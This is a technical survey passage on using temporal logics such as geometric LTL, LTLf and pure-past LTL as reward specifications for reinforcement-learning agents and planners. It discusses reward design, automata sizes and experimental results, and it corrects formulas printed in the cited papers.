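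(The 2017 paper uses the symbol μ for the chance of continuing in some places and the chance of expiring in others. It also prints a different formula for $V$, which would give a perfectly safe action a value of only 0.09 when μ is 0.9. In later papers by Yang and colleagues, the subscript is the chance of expiring, so their $F_{0.9}$ has a very short window.)

As of 2021, nobody had proved that agents can learn geometric LTL with a guarantee. Yang, Littman and Carbin (2023) proved this in *Computably Continuous Reinforcement-Learning Objectives are PAC-learnable*, using a definition of PAC learning that does not require the number of steps to be polynomial. They argue that once all the windows close at the same step, later labels no longer matter. If each window closes with probability 0.1 per step, the chance that this has not happened within $H$ steps is $0.9^H$ for one operator and $0.99^H$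 for two. For that chance to fall below 1%, $H$ must be at least 44 for one operator, 459 for two and 4,603 for three. The proof therefore guarantees learning from a finite amount of experience, but the horizon it uses grows exponentially with the number of operators.

### The specification MDP

To train an agent, Littman and colleagues turn the formula into a specification MDP. This is a small machine that reads labels like a DFA, but some of its transitions are random. For $\neg h\ U_m\ o$, it has a starting state, an accepting state and a rejecting state. From the starting state, it moves as follows:

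| Label | Next state |
|---|---|
| contains o | accepting |
| contains h but not o | rejecting |
| contains neither | starting state with probability m, rejecting with probability 1 − m |

Pairing this machine with the environment gives an ordinary MDP. A run ends when the machine accepts or rejects, and the agent receives a reward of 1 for acceptance. The expected reward is then the probability of satisfying the formula, taken over the randomness in both the environment and the window's length.

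In the choice of routes, the wet floor scores 0. The stairwell route scores $(1-p)m^2$, because the window must continue twice before the robot reaches the office. The stairwell route therefore wins for every $p$ below 1, whatever the value of $m$. (The paper names the other action at this point, contradicting its own earlier analysis.)

Random windows also keep the machine small. A fixed limit of 100 steps would require a counter, but if a window continues with the same probability after every step, the machine doesn't need to track how long it has been open.

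Littman and colleagues demonstrate the method on a 5×5 grid with the formula

$$(\neg\text{blue}\ U_m\ \text{red}) \land F_m(\text{red} \land F_m\,\text{green}).$$

The agent must reach a red cell without touching blue, and then reach green. Each move has a 0.02 chance of going in the wrong direction. Combining the grid's 25 cells with the specification gives 98 states. In one layout, blue cells form a partial wall between red and green. The optimal policy goes round the wall to reach red and then straight through it to reach green, since the formula forbids blue only until the agent reaches red. These results come from solving the combined MDP, and the paper has no experiments in which an agent learns by trial and error.

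### Choosing the window lengths

The designer has to choose a value of $m$ for every operator, and a good choice depends on the environment. If the office is 50 moves away, the probability of satisfying $F_m o$ is at most 0.005 with $m = 0.9$, but up to 0.61 with $m = 0.99$. This weakens the claim that the specifications are independent of the environment, because a formula copied from a small office to a large one may need new values of $m$.

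Windows that are too short can also make the agent choose a risky policy. In the earlier choice between the corridor and the slow lift, $F_m o$ with $m = 0.9$ has a value of 0.45 for the corridor and 0.074 for the lift, so the robot still takes the risky corridor.

For safety rules, a short window gives little weight to late failures. With $m = 0.9$, a robot that first enters a hazard at step 50 satisfies $G_m\neg h$ with probability $1 - 0.9^{50}$, or about 0.995. Raising $m$ to 0.999 lowers this to about 0.05 but makes the value far more sensitive to errors in the estimated probabilities.

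### What nested windows mean

In *Policy Synthesis and Reinforcement Learning for Discounted LTL*, Alur, Bastani and colleagues (2023) replace random expiry with fixed discounts. They object that geometric LTL has "unclear semantics for nesting operators". In the coffee errand $F_m(c \land F_m o)$, for example, the outer window could limit only the time until the robot picks up coffee, or the whole errand.

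In the 2017 specification MDP of Littman and colleagues, the outer window keeps running while the robot carries the coffee, which matches the second reading. Yang and colleagues' 2023 formal definition uses the first. Suppose the robot picks up coffee at step 3 and reaches the office at step 6, with $m = 0.9$ for both operators. Under the 2017 construction, the outer window must continue six times and the inner one three times, so the run scores $0.9^9 = 0.39$. Under the 2023 definition, each window must continue three times, so the run scores $0.9^6 = 0.53$.

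The two versions differ much more on $G_m F_m b$, "keep returning to the charger". In the 2017 construction, the outer window can close while the robot still owes a visit to the charger, and this counts as success. In the 2023 definition, the robot must still make that visit before the inner window closes. Applying both to three runs, again with $m = 0.9$ throughout, gives these scores:

| Run | 2017 construction | 2023 definition | LTL |
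|---|---|---|---|
| starts at the charger and returns every ten steps | 0.535 | 0.363 | 1 |
| starts at the charger, leaves and never returns | 0.526 | 0.100 | 0 |
| is never at the charger | 0.474 | 0 | 0 |

The 2017 construction gives the robot almost no reason to return. Lengthening both windows equally does not help, because a robot that never charges scores $m/(1+m)$, which rises towards one half. Lengthening only the outer window helps, lowering that robot's score to 0.083 when the outer $m$ is 0.99 and the inner $m$ is 0.9.

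Some LTL equivalences also fail. The 2017 construction gives the two halves of an "and" independent windows, so $F_m o \land F_m o$ is harder to satisfy than $F_m o$. If the robot reaches the office at step 5, the single formula scores $0.9^5 = 0.59$ and the repeated one scores $0.9^{10} = 0.35$. Simplifying a formula by the rules of LTL may therefore change what the agent learns.

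## 2017 to 2026: finite-trace formulas as rewards for learning agents

An LTLf or LDLf formula is true or false of a run that has ended, but a learning agent usually receives a reward after every step. Two papers from 2017 dealt with this by treating every prefix of a run as a complete run. *Decision-Making with Non-Markovian Rewards*, by Camacho, Chen and colleagues, used LTLf, and *Specifying Non-Markovian Rewards in MDPs Using LDL on Finite Traces*, by Brafman, De Giacomo and Patrizi, used LDLf. Both papers pair each formula with a number, as Bacchus and colleagues did in 1996, and the agent receives that number after every step at which the formula is true of the run so far.

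If each prefix counts as a complete run, the proposition "last" is true at the current step. The pair (F(last ∧ b) : 1) therefore rewards every step at the charger. So does (G F b : 1), because the two formulas are equivalent on finite traces. The pair (F o : 1) rewards the first office visit and every step after it, just as O c does for the first coffee. Both papers use "last" to reward only the first occurrence of an event. For an office visit, the formula is ¬o U (o ∧ last).

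Both methods build a DFA for each formula and add its state to the environment's state, so a new reward formula only adds one component. Brafman and colleagues prove that if each DFA is as small as possible, no states of the combined automaton can be merged. This holds if the states must record which formulas are true, but an agent only needs the total reward. With (F o : 1) and (G ¬o : 1), exactly one formula is true at every step, so the robot always receives 1 and needs no memory, but the construction still records whether it has been to the office.

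### Payment at every prefix or at the end

Brafman and colleagues also describe a terminal reward, which the agent receives once, when the run stops, for the formulas that are true of the whole run. This can favour a different policy from per-prefix rewards. The table compares expected total rewards on runs from step 0 to step 20, with a reward of 1 and no discounting.

| Formula | Policy | Per-prefix payment | Terminal payment |
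|---|---|---|---|
| F o | reaches the office at step 1 with probability one half, otherwise never | 10 | 0.5 |
| F o | always reaches the office at step 12 | 9 | 1 |
| G ¬h | always enters a hazard at step 20, but not before | 20 | 0 |
| G ¬h | enters a hazard at step 1 with probability 0.1, otherwise never | 19 | 0.9 |

For F o, per-prefix rewards make early arrival so valuable that the robot earns a higher expected return by taking a risk. With a terminal reward, the expected return depends only on the probability of arriving by step 20. For G ¬h, a robot that meets a hazard at the last step loses one of 21 per-prefix rewards, but loses the entire terminal reward.

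Giving rewards only at the end of a trace also means that the agent gets no credit for conditions that no longer hold. With the pairs (F(last ∧ o) : 1) and (F(last ∧ b) : 1), a robot rewarded after every prefix can collect rewards at both the office and the charger, but a robot rewarded only at the end has to choose one because it cannot finish in both places.

### What ends a run

If the reward depends on the whole run, the designer has to decide when the run ends, for example by setting a time limit. Braun (2021), in *Getting to school on time*, studied agents that must satisfy a finite-trace formula before a fixed deadline. The best action then depends on the time left. In the earlier choice between the corridor and the slow lift (with ε = 0.01), the corridor gives the better chance of arriving in time if 69 or fewer steps remain; otherwise the lift does.

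A policy that depends only on the cell and the DFA state must make the same choice in both cases. Braun shows that discounting and penalties for each step, the usual ways to hurry an agent, do not solve this problem. Adding the time to the agent's state solves it, but a 200-step limit turns the coffee errand's 324 pairs of cell and DFA state into 64,800 states. Braun's QTRM-learning algorithm learns policies that depend on the time. On a slippery grid, the agent had 6 steps to collect a rope and reach a friend, or 15 steps if it had to collect three ropes in order first. QTRM-learning needed much less experience than the simpler algorithms Braun compared it with.

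Some time limits exist only for training. Braun notes that researchers often divide an endless task into finite episodes, mainly so that the agent learns to perform well from the starting states. A robot carrying coffee when an episode is cut off has not broken G(c → F o), because the task does not end there and the robot could still have delivered the coffee.

A run can also end when the DFA reaches a particular state. In experiments by De Giacomo and colleagues, an episode ended when the formula became true, when it could no longer become true, or after a maximum number of actions. For F o, this rule limits per-prefix rewards to one. But G ¬h is already true at a safe starting step, so the episode would end before the robot moved. Both formulas work if the episode ends only when no continuation could change whether the formula is true, or when time runs out.

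Brafman and colleagues instead let the agent end the run. They add an action, "stop", whose only effect is to make a new proposition, "done", true. No action is available after that, and the agent receives the reward for φ only if φ is true of the run and "done" is true at its last step. (The paper writes the condition as done ∧ φ, which would require "done" at step 0.)

### Satisfying a rule by doing nothing

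If the robot can stop at any time, a terminal reward for G ¬h gives it a reason to stop at once, because a run with one safe label satisfies the formula. If each step of work carries a 1% risk of a hazard, 200 steps of work reduce the chance of a reward to $0.99^{200}$, about 0.13. A per-prefix reward instead gives the robot a reason to stay safe for as long as possible and never stop, but still no reason to work.

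The designer can fix this by including the work in the formula, as in G ¬h ∧ F o. If the work is a shift of a certain length, the designer can add a chain of strong nexts. For example, X X X true requires a trace of at least four labels.

The rule G(c → F o) has a similar weakness. Under terminal reward, a robot that never touches the coffee machine does as well as one that delivers every coffee. Under per-prefix reward, the idle robot does better, because the formula is false while a coffee awaits delivery. If the office is three moves from the machine, the other robot misses three rewards per delivery. Brafman and colleagues use a formula of this shape for coffee requests. In their version, a person makes the request, so the robot cannot avoid the duty, but it still receives rewards before anyone asks for coffee.

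Adding F c requires at least one coffee. A designer who wants the robot to keep delivering can use per-prefix payment with

$$F(c \land X(\neg o\ U\ (o \land \text{last}))),$$

which is true only at the first office step after a coffee. The robot then earns nothing for idleness and one reward for each delivery.

Satisfying G ¬h for 200 steps does not guarantee that ¬h will hold at step 201. The robot may be rolling towards the stairs when the episode ends, and a reward given only at the end does not discourage this.

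If the robot can finish work for the day, G ¬h ∧ F(last ∧ b) requires it to end the run at its charger. It will then remain safe if it stays there and the charger is safe. If it has to keep working, the designer needs a goal defined over infinite traces and should treat the 200-step limit as an interruption in training.

### The restraining bolt

De Giacomo and colleagues used rewards defined by finite-trace formulas to change the behaviour of an agent that already has a task. They call their addition a restraining bolt, after a device that controls droids in *Star Wars*. The agent has its own reward and state features, while the bolt has LTLf or LDLf formulas about other features, each with its own reward.

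In one example, a robot serves drinks and snacks at a party. It observes its own position and the locations of items and people, and earns a reward for each delivery. The restraining bolt has access to each person's identity, age and the items they have received. Its rule is that everyone should get exactly one drink and one snack, and that minors should get no alcohol. The robot never observes ages or past deliveries. From the bolt, it receives only rewards and the current states of the DFAs for the bolt's formulas.

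The paper's main theorem is that the agent can learn an optimal policy from its own features and the DFA states with an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm. According to the proof, the bolt's current features make no further difference, because each DFA's next state depends only on its current state and the bolt's *next* features.

This does not account for the effect that the current features can have on the next ones. Suppose a light at the office is green (g) at even-numbered steps and red at odd ones, and only the bolt observes it. The rule is ¬o U (o ∧ g), so the light must be green when the robot first enters the office. If the office is an odd number of moves away, the robot has to wait an odd number of times on the way. A policy that remembers earlier steps can wait exactly once, but one based on the cell and the DFA state cannot, because neither changes while the robot waits.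 The theorem must therefore also assume that the agent's features, the DFA states and the action determine the probabilities of what happens next.

The experiments suggest that learning can succeed without it. In the video game Breakout, the agent observed the paddle's position and the ball's position and direction, but not the bricks, even though they affect where the ball bounces.

| Task | Agent's abilities | Bolt's rule | Training time |
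|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout, 4×6 bricks | move the paddle and fire | clear the columns from left to right | 5 minutes |
| Breakout, 4×5 bricks | move the paddle | the same | 1 hour |
| Sapientino | move in four directions | visit two cells of each colour, with the colours in a fixed order | 3 minutes |
| Sapientino | drive forwards or backwards and turn | visit all three cells of each colour, in the same order | 1 hour |
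| Cocktail party | move, grasp and deliver | one drink and one snack each, no alcohol for minors | 3 minutes |

Sapientino is a children's game in which a robot moves over a 5×7 grid and beeps to mark a visit to a cell. With seven colours, the highest possible scores under the two rules are 14 and 21, and the agents reached both. At the two-guest party, the robot learned to make all four deliveries correctly after about a minute of simulation.

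These results show that agents can learn such rules, but not how reliably they do so. De Giacomo and colleagues chose training times long enough for the agent to always find a policy consistent with the rule, and they did not compare the bolt with other methods. They also do not guarantee that the agent will obey the rule during or after training. The bolt only adds rewards, so the designer has to make them large enough, relative to the agent's own, to affect its behaviour.

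One of the printed Sapientino formulas can be satisfied by doing too little. Let $v_1$, $v_2$ and $v_3$ stand for visits to the three cells of a colour, and $a$ for any beep. The part meant to require a second visit is

$$\bigvee_{j} G\Big(v_j \to X\big(\neg a\ U\ \bigvee_{k \ne j} v_k\big)\Big).$$

This requires at least one of the three cells to meet the condition "any visit here leads to a visit to another cell of the same colour". A cell that the robot never visits meets it automatically, so one visit per colour is enough. The repair is to require the first visit and what follows it together:

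$$\neg a\ U\ \bigvee_{j} \Big(v_j \land X\big(\neg a\ U\ \bigvee_{k \ne j} v_k\big)\Big).$$

Since the agent did reach 14, the experiment itself presumably used a correct version.

### Partial rewards for progress

An agent that receives no reward until a formula becomes true may never find a run that satisfies it. The restraining bolt experiments therefore used reward shaping, which gives the agent partial rewards for progress through the DFA. Camacho and colleagues had measured the effect of such shaping in 2017.

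They assign each DFA state $q$ a number $\Phi(q)$, called its potential. When the DFA moves from $q$ to $q'$, the agent receives an extra reward of

$$\gamma\Phi(q') - \Phi(q).$$

At the end of the run, a compulsory final action subtracts the potential of the current state. For the coffee errand, the potentials could be 0 for "no coffee yet", 50 for "coffee picked up" and 100 for "done". Without discounting, the robot gets 50 for picking up the coffee and 50 for delivering it, then loses 100 at the end. If it never delivers the coffee, it gets 50 and loses 50. The extra rewards add up to zero in both cases, so they cannot change which policy is best. With a discount factor of 0.9, each step carrying the coffee gives an extra reward of 0.9 × 50 − 50 = −5, which encourages the robot to hurry. The discounted total of the extra rewards is still zero.

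Camacho and colleagues tested shaping with four versions of PROST, then a leading planner, and with UCT, a simpler search method. In one set of problems, a student earns a reward for passing every course without taking any before its prerequisites. The potential rose with each course passed and fell to zero if the student took a course out of order. The table shows how many of 30 attempts earned the reward.

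| Planner | 3 years of 3 courses | 4 years of 2 | 4 years of 3 | 4 years of 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PROST, no shaping | 2 to 30 | 30 | 0 to 2 | 0 |
| PROST, shaping | 30 | 30 | 30 | 30 |
| UCT, no shaping | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| UCT, shaping | 29 | 30 | 29 | 30 |

Shaping was bound to help here, because each course passed in order is a step towards the reward. The other test, which was less favourable to shaping, used a 3×3 grid with a spreading fire. After ten steps, the planner received 100 for each cell that had never burned for more than two turns in a row. Shaping raised UCT's average from 423 to 527. PROST averaged between 617 and 637 with shaping and ran out of memory without it. Doing nothing earned 263, because some cells met the condition without intervention. Each cell's potential was 100 until it violated the condition and 0 afterwards, so shaping moved the loss from the end of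 the run to the moment of the violation.

Both tests involved search in a known environment, so they are only indirect evidence about learning. *Expressive Temporal Specifications for Reward Monitoring* tested learning agents with a different partial reward, the formula's graded truth value after every step. Once the agent violates a safety formula, it receives zero or a fixed penalty for the rest of the run. These graded rewards worked at least as well as true-or-false rewards, and better in some environments.

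Unlike potentials, graded rewards can change which policy is best. Suppose F o has the value 0.9 when the robot is next to the office, and 20 steps remain. Moving into the office succeeds with probability 0.8 and otherwise ends the run. Waiting outside earns 18, while trying to enter earns 16 on average. With true-or-false rewards, waiting would earn nothing, so trying to enter would be better.

### Conditions on numbers and data

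All these methods need a labelling function, which someone usually has to program. Olivieri, Gianola and colleagues (2026), in *Do It for HER*, let designers write the conditions inside the formula instead. They use LTLfMT, "linear temporal logic modulo theories over finite traces", in which conditions on numbers and other data replace atomic propositions. One of their conditions, for a warehouse robot that must pick up a particular light object, is

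$$(x - x_o)^2 + (y - y_o)^2 < r^2 \ \land\ i = \text{"H123"} \ \land\ \text{weight} < 10.$$

The language has three layers. Terms combine variables and constants with functions such as addition. Conditions compare terms and can use "and", "or", "not", "for all" and "there exists". Temporal formulas combine conditions with "and", "or", strong and weak next, and U. The grammar does not list G, but on finite traces G φ is equivalent to φ U (φ ∧ last).

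Full LTLfMT can also compare a variable's value at one step with its value at the next, for example to require that the battery level rises. These comparisons make the logic undecidable in general, so Olivieri and colleagues leave them out. A designer who needs one could store the variable's previous value as an extra variable.

Without these comparisons, the method can replace each condition with a proposition and build an ordinary DFA. At each step, a program called an SMT solver determines which conditions are true. The language therefore adds no temporal patterns to LTLf, but designers don't have to write a separate labelling program for each task. If a condition doesn't use "for all" or "there exists", checking it takes only simple arithmetic once the agent has observed all the variables.

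The learning method adds two kinds of artificial experience to DDPG, a deep reinforcement learning algorithm for continuous actions. Counterfactual experience replays each move as if the DFA had been in each of its other states. When the robot enters the office without coffee, it also learns what would have happened if it had been carrying some. Hindsight experience replay treats the place where a run ended as the goal, so a car that misses its parking space can still learn how to reach the spot where it stopped.

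Olivieri and colleagues tested the combination on four driving tasks, with 20 training runs per method. In two of the tasks, the car had to visit one checkpoint before reaching its goal. In the other two, it had to visit two checkpoints first, in either order.

| Task | Checkpoints | Goal | Step limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| task_1 | A | within 0.03 of a point | 200 |
| task_2 | A and B | within 0.03 of a point | 200 |
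| parking_1 | A | parked in a space | 200 |
| parking_2 | A and B | parked in a space | 300 |

DDPG by itself failed on both parking tasks, and only the combined method learned parking_2. In three further tasks, a two-jointed arm had to move its hand to the left and then to a target. In two of these, the hand also had to pass close to the arm's base before reaching the target. The target's radius was 0.005 in the hardest task and 0.01 in the other two. No method had the best success rate throughout, but the combined method learned faster in the two easier tasks.

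The parking condition itself is rather loose. With θ for the car's heading, it is

$$|x - 0.18| + 0.2\,|y - 0.14| + 0.02\,|\sin\theta| + 0.02\,|\cos\theta - 1| < 0.0144.$$

A car in exactly the right position can be about 33 degrees off and still satisfy the parking condition. The condition also doesn't restrict speed, and the F in front of it requires it to hold at only one step, so a car that drives straight through the space counts as parked. The car observes its own velocity, so a designer could fix this by adding a speed limit to the condition.

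## 2020 to 2026: the return of past-time formulas

The learning methods of the previous section need a DFA, whose size can be doubly exponential in the length of the LTLf formula. In 2020, De Giacomo and colleagues argued that designers could avoid one of the two exponentials by writing formulas that describe the past instead of the future. A pure-past LTL (PPLTL) formula of length $n$ has a DFA with at most $2^{O(n)}$ states.

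### Two reversals

The proof starts by replacing each past operator with its future counterpart, so Y becomes X, S becomes U, O becomes F and H becomes G. A run satisfies the past formula exactly when the reversed run satisfies the new formula. For example, o ∧ Y(¬o S c), which is true at the first office step after a coffee, becomes o ∧ X(¬o U c). The run {c}, {}, {o} satisfies the past formula, and its reverse, {o}, {}, {c}, satisfies the new one.

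The next step is to build an alternating automaton for the swapped formula, whose size grows only in proportion to the formula's length. Two states are enough here, A for the whole formula and B for ¬o U c. Each has a rule for accepting a trace made up of one label and a remainder:

- A accepts if the label contains o and B accepts the remainder.
- B accepts if the label contains c, or if the label does not contain o and B accepts the remainder.

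Neither state accepts the empty trace.

A trace's first label and the set of states that accept the remainder determine which states accept the whole trace. A machine can therefore start with the empty set at the end of the reversed run and work back one label at a time. Because the reversed run ends where the original began, the machine reads the robot's labels in the order they occur. It is a DFA whose states are sets of automaton states, and it accepts whenever its current set contains A.

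| Step | Label | Set after reading the label | o ∧ Y(¬o S c) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | {} | empty | false |
| 1 | {c} | {B} | false |
| 2, 3 | {} | {B} | false |
| 4 | {o} | {A} | true |
| 5 | {o} | empty | false |

For a past-time formula, an alternating automaton with ten states gives a DFA with at most $2^{10} = 1{,}024$ states, because each DFA state is a set of the automaton's states. For an LTLf formula, the automaton reads the run in the opposite direction, and which states accept the remainder depends on labels that have not occurred yet. The usual construction first makes the automaton nondeterministic and then deterministic, which can turn ten states into as many as $2^{1024}$.

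The 1997 translation by Bacchus and colleagues used a different form of the same idea. It adds at most one Boolean variable per temporal operator, and $n$ such variables have at most $2^n$ combinations of values. In the table, B is in the set exactly when the variable for Y(¬o S c) will be true at the next step.

### What the bound does not give

A property has the same smallest DFA whichever logic describes it. The coffee errand needs three states whether the designer writes F(c ∧ F o) or O(o ∧ O c), so rewriting it as a past-time formula does not shrink the learning problem. The bound guarantees only that a short past-time formula never describes a property whose smallest DFA is doubly exponential in the formula's length.

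Replacing each future operator with its past counterpart can reverse the order of events that a formula requires. For example, it turns F(c ∧ F o), which requires coffee and then the office, into O(c ∧ O o), which requires the office and then coffee.

PPLTL and LTLf can express exactly the same properties, but the known translations between them can make a formula triply exponentially larger. To translate an LTLf formula into PPLTL, De Giacomo and colleagues build its DFA, which can be doubly exponential in the size of the formula, and then turn the DFA into a past formula by a method from 1990, which can add a third exponential. The three exponentials in the opposite direction come from building the DFA, making it deterministic again after reversing it, and turning the result into a formula. Translating an LTLf formula into PPLTL would add far more than the smaller DFA saves, so only designers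 who can write a short past formula from the start benefit.

For those designers, the worst-case time to solve an MDP with temporal rewards falls from doubly to singly exponential in the length of the reward formulas. The advantage disappears if every action has only one possible outcome, because a planner can then use a nondeterministic automaton instead of a DFA.

### Each logic can be exponentially shorter

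Suppose a run must end with a label that has occurred before. With the robot's four propositions, the LTLf formula is

$$F\big(X\,\text{true} \land (c \leftrightarrow F(\text{last} \land c)) \land (o \leftrightarrow F(\text{last} \land o)) \land (h \leftrightarrow F(\text{last} \land h)) \land (b \leftrightarrow F(\text{last} \land b))\big).$$

Each further proposition adds one short part. A DFA for this requirement needs a different state for each set of labels that may have occurred, because any label could come next. Four propositions give 16 possible labels and $2^{16}$, or 65,536, sets of labels, and five give over four billion sets. Since a past formula of length $n$ has a DFA with at most $2^{O(n)}$ states, any past formula for this requirement must grow exponentially with the number of propositions.

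Reversing the runs gives an example in which the past formula is shorter. The property "some later label repeats the first one" has a past formula of the same shape, except that O replaces F, Y replaces X, and a proposition marking the first step replaces "last". Every LTLf formula for this property is exponentially long.

Artale, Geatti and colleagues (2023) proved both results with these two requirements in *LTL over Finite Words Can Be Exponentially More Succinct Than Pure-Past LTL*. Their argument needs small repairs. The printed formulas do not exclude comparing a step with itself, so the LTLf formula accepts the trace {o}, {}, even though its last label is new. A nondeterministic automaton can check that some label occurs twice by guessing which label will repeat and remembering only that one, so it does not need doubly exponentially many states, as the paper claims it does. It does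 need that many to check the negation, "no label occurs twice", which is enough for the theorem because negating a formula barely changes its length.

Any translation between the two logics must therefore increase formula length at least singly exponentially in the worst case, and the best known upper bound is triply exponential. Better bounds are known for less general translations. Artale, Geatti and colleagues' *An optimal pastification algorithm for LTL[X, F] and LTL[X,G]* (2026) gave a singly exponential method for LTL formulas whose only temporal operators are X and F. One of its rules restates a formula from the latest step it mentions, so c ∧ X X o, "coffee now and the office two steps later", becomes X X(Y Y c ∧ o). The method always produces a past formula that must become true at some step. It is optimal because, as *Succinctness of Cosafety Fragments of LTL via Combinatorial Proof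 Systems* (2024) had shown, some formulas of this kind need exponentially long past versions.

### A new ticket for every bus ride

De Giacomo and colleagues compare the two styles on the rule "every time you took the bus, you bought a new ticket beforehand". The past version is

$$H(\text{ride} \to Y(\neg\text{ride}\ S\ \text{buy})).$$

At every ride, there must be an earlier purchase with no other ride in between. The LTLf version, which they take from a 2004 paper, is

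$$(\text{buy}\ R\ \text{ride}) \land G\big(\text{ride} \to (\text{buy} \lor X(\text{buy}\ R\ \neg\text{ride}))\big).$$

The first part should forbid rides until after the first purchase, but as printed it requires a ride at every step up to the first purchase. It is missing a negation and should be buy R ¬ride. The rest of the formula forbids another ride after each ride until after a new purchase, unless the passenger also bought a ticket during the ride.

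Even with the negation restored, the formula is false on the run {buy}, {ride}, where the passenger obeys the rule. At the last step, "ride" is true and "buy" is false, so the formula requires X(buy R ¬ride) to be true. But X is the strong next, so X(buy R ¬ride) is false when there is no next step.

| Run | Past version | LTLf as printed | Negation restored | Negation restored, N for X |
|---|---|---|---|---|
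| {buy}, {ride} | true | false | false | true |
| {buy}, {ride}, {} | true | false | true | true |
| {buy}, {ride}, {ride} | false | false | false | false |

With strong next, a passenger who bought a ticket satisfies the rule only if the run continues after the last ride. Weak next removes this condition and makes the two versions equivalent. Declare's alternate precedence pattern, which expresses nearly the same rule with office visits in place of rides and coffees in place of tickets, had the same fault. The past version avoids the problem because it never refers to a step after the ride. Its boundary case is the start of the run, where Y is false, which is correct here because nobody can have bought a ticket before step 0.

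### Permissions and promises

Rules about what must come before an event are usually easier to write with past operators, and rules about what must follow an event with future operators. The table gives equivalent formulas for several requirements on the office robot, where "start" abbreviates ¬Y true.

| Requirement | PPLTL | LTLf |
|---|---|---|
| finish at the charger | b | F(last ∧ b) |
| finish at the charger, having been to the office | b ∧ O o | F(o ∧ F(b ∧ last)) |
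| no office visit before the first coffee | H(o → O c) | ¬o W c |
| reach the office with no hazard before it | O(o ∧ ¬Y O h) | ¬h U o |
| every coffee leads to an office visit | (¬c S o) ∨ H ¬c | G(c → F o) |
| be at the office at step 3 | O(o ∧ Y Y Y start) | X X X o |

The past formula for "every coffee leads to an office visit" has to describe the robot's situation at the end of the run. The robot must have picked up no coffee since its last office visit, or none at all. This condition is less direct than the future requirement in G(c → F o), but it matches the DFA's accepting state, "no coffee waiting".

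Past formulas also list events in reverse. "Coffee, then the office at a later step" is O(o ∧ Y O c), with the last event outermost. *Planning for Temporally Extended Goals in Pure-Past Linear Temporal Logic* (De Giacomo, Favorito and Fuggitti, 2022) describes the pattern O(a ∧ Y O(b ∧ …)) as doing a, b and so on in sequence, but the formula requires b to come before a. The paper recommends PPLTL whenever a property is natural to express in it. One of its examples is a robot that completes a task and has stayed out of an area since someone sanitised it, which takes one S operator.

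Many common rules are short in both past and future form. Bonassi, De Giacomo and colleagues (2023), in *Planning for Temporally Extended Goals in Pure-Past Linear Temporal Logic*, list past and future versions of 17 Declare patterns and eight conditions from the planning language PDDL3. They report checking each pair by comparing DFAs, but one printed pair does not match. The future formula for "at most one coffee", ¬(F c ∧ X F c), rejects even a single coffee if the robot picks it up after step 0. They found no easy past version for one family of goals from earlier work, with nested U operators.

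### Planning with past goals

The program Plan4Past turns a planning problem with a PPLTL goal into an ordinary problem of reaching a goal state. It adds one Boolean variable for each Y and each S in the goal and updates these variables after every action, much as the 1997 method did for rewards. Any planner that supports the necessary features can then solve the resulting problem.

Earlier translations for LTLf goals had to account for an unknown future. One, called Exp in the paper, builds a nondeterministic automaton that can be exponentially large. Another, Poly, stays small but adds artificial actions that the planner uses to update the automaton between real actions. Bonassi and colleagues ran all three with the planner LAMA, allowing 30 minutes per problem. The table shows how many problems each solved.

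| Problems | Number | Plan4Past | Exp | Poly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| goals from earlier work | 32 | 32 | 20 | 32 |
| new goals: stacking blocks | 21 | 21 | 1 | 1 |
| new goals: planetary rovers | 40 | 33 | 22 | 6 |
| new goals: production orders | 30 | 7 | 8 | 5 |
| new goals: lifts | 29 | 29 | 29 | 4 |
| total | 152 | 122 | 80 | 48 |

On the earlier goals, Plan4Past was 5 to 15 times as fast as Poly on average. In Poly's plans for these problems, 94.3% of the actions were artificial. The main difference between Plan4Past and Exp was translation time. Plan4Past translated 94.7% of the problems within ten seconds, while Exp translated only seven of the new block-stacking problems at all. The searches that followed were often about the same size.

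The choice of problems favours Plan4Past. Bonassi and colleagues wrote the 120 new goals in PPLTL first and then translated them into LTLf, and left out the family with nested U operators. Plan4Past leads Exp by 42 problems, and block-stacking problems, old and new, account for 27 of these. The results are good evidence that past goals work well when they are natural to write, but weaker evidence about goals in general.

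The theoretical advantage should matter more when actions have uncertain outcomes, because the planner then needs a deterministic automaton. In *FOND Planning for Pure-Past Linear Temporal Logic Goals*, also from 2023, Bonassi, De Giacomo and colleagues tested planners on such problems, where a plan must cover every outcome an action might have. The best version of Plan4Past solved 252 of 333 problems, and the best existing tool for LTLf goals solved 166. All the systems solved the 43 problems taken from earlier work, so the difference comes entirely from the 290 new ones.

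The results depended on the planner as well as the logic. A second version of Plan4Past, which used a different planner, solved only 159 problems. The LTLf tool was quicker on easy problems, and Plan4Past took about 30 seconds to overtake it in the number solved.

One kind of goal for the rovers shows how much the wording of a formula can affect performance. The goal F(F g₁ ∨ F g₂ ∨ …) requires the rover to complete at least one task. The LTLf tool reduced this formula to a tiny automaton and solved all 40 problems, averaging 2.8 seconds on those that all the systems solved. Plan4Past follows the formula as written, so it could not use this simplification. It solved 37 problems and averaged 27.4 seconds.

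The other goal was G F(G g₁ ∨ G g₂ ∨ …). On a finite trace, this only requires one of the tasks to count as complete at the last step. In PPLTL it is g₁ ∨ g₂ ∨ …, an ordinary planning goal with no temporal operator, but Bonassi and colleagues added redundant H operators to give the two versions the same depth. Plan4Past still solved 23 problems, while the LTLf tool solved seven.

### Past formulas in a learning agent

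De Giacomo and colleagues include reinforcement learning among the problems that benefit from the smaller automata. *Solving MDPs with LTLf+ and PPLTL+ Temporal Objectives* (2025) uses past formulas as parts of infinite-trace goals for MDPs. The planning results do not carry over directly to learning, because a planner starts with a model of its environment, while a learner has to learn by trial and error.

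A learning agent can use the added variables as its memory. For a reward on o ∧ Y(¬o S c), it needs only one bit, which records Y(¬o S c), so the office grid has 216 pairs of cell and bit value. The agent can update the bit as each label arrives, so no one has to build a DFA first.

The same bit can support action masking, which removes forbidden actions from the agent's choices. Under the rule H(o → Y(¬o S c)), the mask blocks any move into the office while the bit is false. The agent only needs to know which moves lead into the office. If the floor is slippery and a move towards the corridor sometimes ends in the office, the designer must block that move too or accept some violations.

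A mask that tests only the next label can also act too late. A mask for H ¬h blocks the step into the stairwell, but not an earlier step onto a slope from which the robot will inevitably slide in. Blocking that earlier step requires knowledge of how the environment behaves, whether the formula refers to the past or the future. No single move violates "every coffee leads to an office visit", so the designer has to encourage deliveries with a reward.

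## 2023: formulas scored by how soon they are satisfied

Littman and colleagues made temporal operators expire at random because "for ever" is a fragile goal for a learning agent. To get the same robustness without randomness, Alur and colleagues adapted a logic from *Discounting in LTL*, which Almagor, Boker and Kupferman (2014) had designed for verification. This logic gives each run a score between 0 and 1 instead of a true-or-false verdict, and later events count for less.

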